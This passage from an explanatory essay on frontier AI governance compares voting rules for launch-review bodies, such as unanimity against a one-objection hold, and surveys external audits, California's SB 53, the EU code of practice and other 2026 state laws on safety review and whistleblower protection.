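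If everyone reasons like this, approvals become less reassuring, and members whose evidence looks bad end up objecting only about 30% of the time in this example. The table compares the results, assuming that the two kinds of error are equally serious and that members don't talk before voting.

| Rule and behaviour | Unsafe launches that go ahead | Safe launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Majority approves; members follow their own evidence | 13% | 13% |
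| Everyone must approve; members follow their own evidence | Almost none | 92% |
| Everyone must approve; members reason about the others' votes | 19% | 48% |

In the last row, the stricter rule is worse than a simple majority on both counts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also show that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under the other voting rules they consider, but not under unanimity.

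Few real reviewers calculate like this, but a looser version of the reasoning is familiar from ordinary meetings, where someone decides that their doubt must be a misunderstanding because six capable colleagues are content. Real reviewers also talk to each other, but discussion may not fix the problem with requiring unanimity. In Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*, Feddersen said that unanimity didn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

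In the first example, the one-objection rule blocks more unsafe launches than the two-objection rule unless it reduces each member's probability of objecting to such a launch from 0.1 to about 0.023. A fall that large is possible in a timid group but seems unlikely elsewhere. The safer design is to let one objection trigger a short hold and a request for specific evidence, and to require a larger vote to refuse the launch outright. A member who thinks a question needs an answer can then object without having to believe that six colleagues are wrong.

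*When Consensus Acquits* draws on the rules of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, to argue that a verdict from a panel that may have been captured can be trusted if there is a bare dissent, but not if it is unanimous. The dissent is a sign that the members were judging for themselves. A board could apply this by sending every unanimous approval of a major launch to an outside reader. Once people know the rule, though, a captured body could get around it by arranging for one member to vote no.

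### Add checks from outside

All the remedies above depend on someone inside the organisation wanting them to work. Outside checks are slower and cruder, but harder for an executive to disable.

An independent auditor can establish whether the body followed its own procedure, who reviewed each file and what happened to the objections. But the audit may measure only compliance, which a company with a vague procedure can easily achieve. Coast IRB's file on the fake medical device, for example, would have satisfied a checklist. The auditor should also answer to the board rather than to management, which would otherwise choose, pay and perhaps replace its own auditor.

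External testers supply facts that the members may not have. They are most useful to a body that has lost its dissenter, because a hesitant member can cite a bad outside result when objecting. A tester who gets access two days before the launch, or who is not allowed to publish, adds little except reassurance.

Publishing overrides changes the executive's incentives. In China, directors' published dissent had consequences for companies even when the disputed proposals passed. A frontier AI company could publish a short notice, with dangerous details removed, whenever it launched over a reviewer's objection. An executive who wanted to avoid the notice would probably press reviewers to withdraw their objections before the vote. The private written judgments partly protect against this, because an auditor who can see that three members objected on Monday and none on Wednesday can require an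 explanation.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that these steps are carried out.

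A board that wants to bind future executives could write the review body's powers into the company's published framework. The law doesn't require an independent review body, a veto or a record of dissent, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It must also publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days. These rules also give a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible in the framework.

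SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting, or forbid them by contract to report, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

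The employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include reporters or outside evaluators. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. This gets objections past a hostile manager, but a launch can happen between two quarterly reports. For example, OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks.

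Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps:

- Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models.
- A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Few reviewers could estimate that with confidence.
- The anonymous channel requires only good faith, but protection from reprisals requires reasonable cause. Someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act.
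- The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both the revenue and computing thresholds in California's AI safety law, so employees elsewhere should check whether the law covers their employer. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that an expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but the law's sponsors narrowed the protection in late negotiations with industry.

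The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says much more about structure. It is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against these companies since August 2026. The code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, asks signatories to divide responsibility for risk among different people. The Commission presumes that a large company has done so if:

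- a committee of the board, or a suitable independent body, oversees risk management;
- executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their own work creates;
- at least one other executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them;
- somebody else, such as a head of internal audit, reports to the board on whether the system works.

This is close to the arrangement in banks. An officer who also helps to run research, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer did, would not be enough to meet the third condition. Signatories must also give reviewers adequate staff, money, information and computing power. If no independent evaluator tested a model, they must explain why to the EU's AI Office. But the code does not provide for a veto, and it mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as an example of a healthy risk culture, alongside anonymous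 surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns.

Illinois enacted the first state requirement for an annual independent audit of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law's whistleblower duties begin on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A federal bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, even if it falls short of a catastrophe, and a version attached to the annual defence bill would include contractors. Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about the bill in August 2026.

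These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do and let them design their own reviews. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. American banks that had to set up risk committees became no safer, which supports this view. But disclosure works only if someone can check it, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, concludes that California still needs to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

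### What the remedies cost

The most certain drawback of the one-objection rule is delay. Under this rule, the hypothetical body holds up 19% of safe launches, some of which would have helped people. A board can limit the damage by reserving the rule for launches that could do severe harm, and by setting a date by which the sponsor must answer the objection and the body must decide again.

Leaks become more likely as more people see the file, and directors, auditors and outside testers all need access to results that may describe how to build a weapon or break into a network. Companies can redact the dangerous parts, but executives may use secrecy as an excuse to keep an awkward objection from the board. Restricting the technical details is safer than hiding the fact that someone objected.

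Deadlock is a risk wherever one member can hold a launch indefinitely. The charter needs to name who resolves it, and that shouldn't be the executive who sponsored the launch. A board committee can do it, provided the launch waits for its decision. If the launch goes ahead automatically after a deadline, executives can get past an objection by waiting.

The hardest problem to control is reviewers who object to protect themselves. A member who will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay has a reason to object whatever the evidence. Suppose this fear adds 0.07 to each member's probability of objecting, whether or not the launch is safe. The one-objection rule would then block 73% of unsafe launches but also 52% of safe ones, and executives would soon look for ways around the body. Personal liability makes this problem worse, and in China it was also associated with more resignations.

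Requiring every objector to say what evidence would resolve their doubt makes purely defensive objections harder to sustain. But the body should ask only for a reason and a test. If it asks the objector to prove that the launch is unsafe, it repeats the demand that Thiokol's engineers could not meet.
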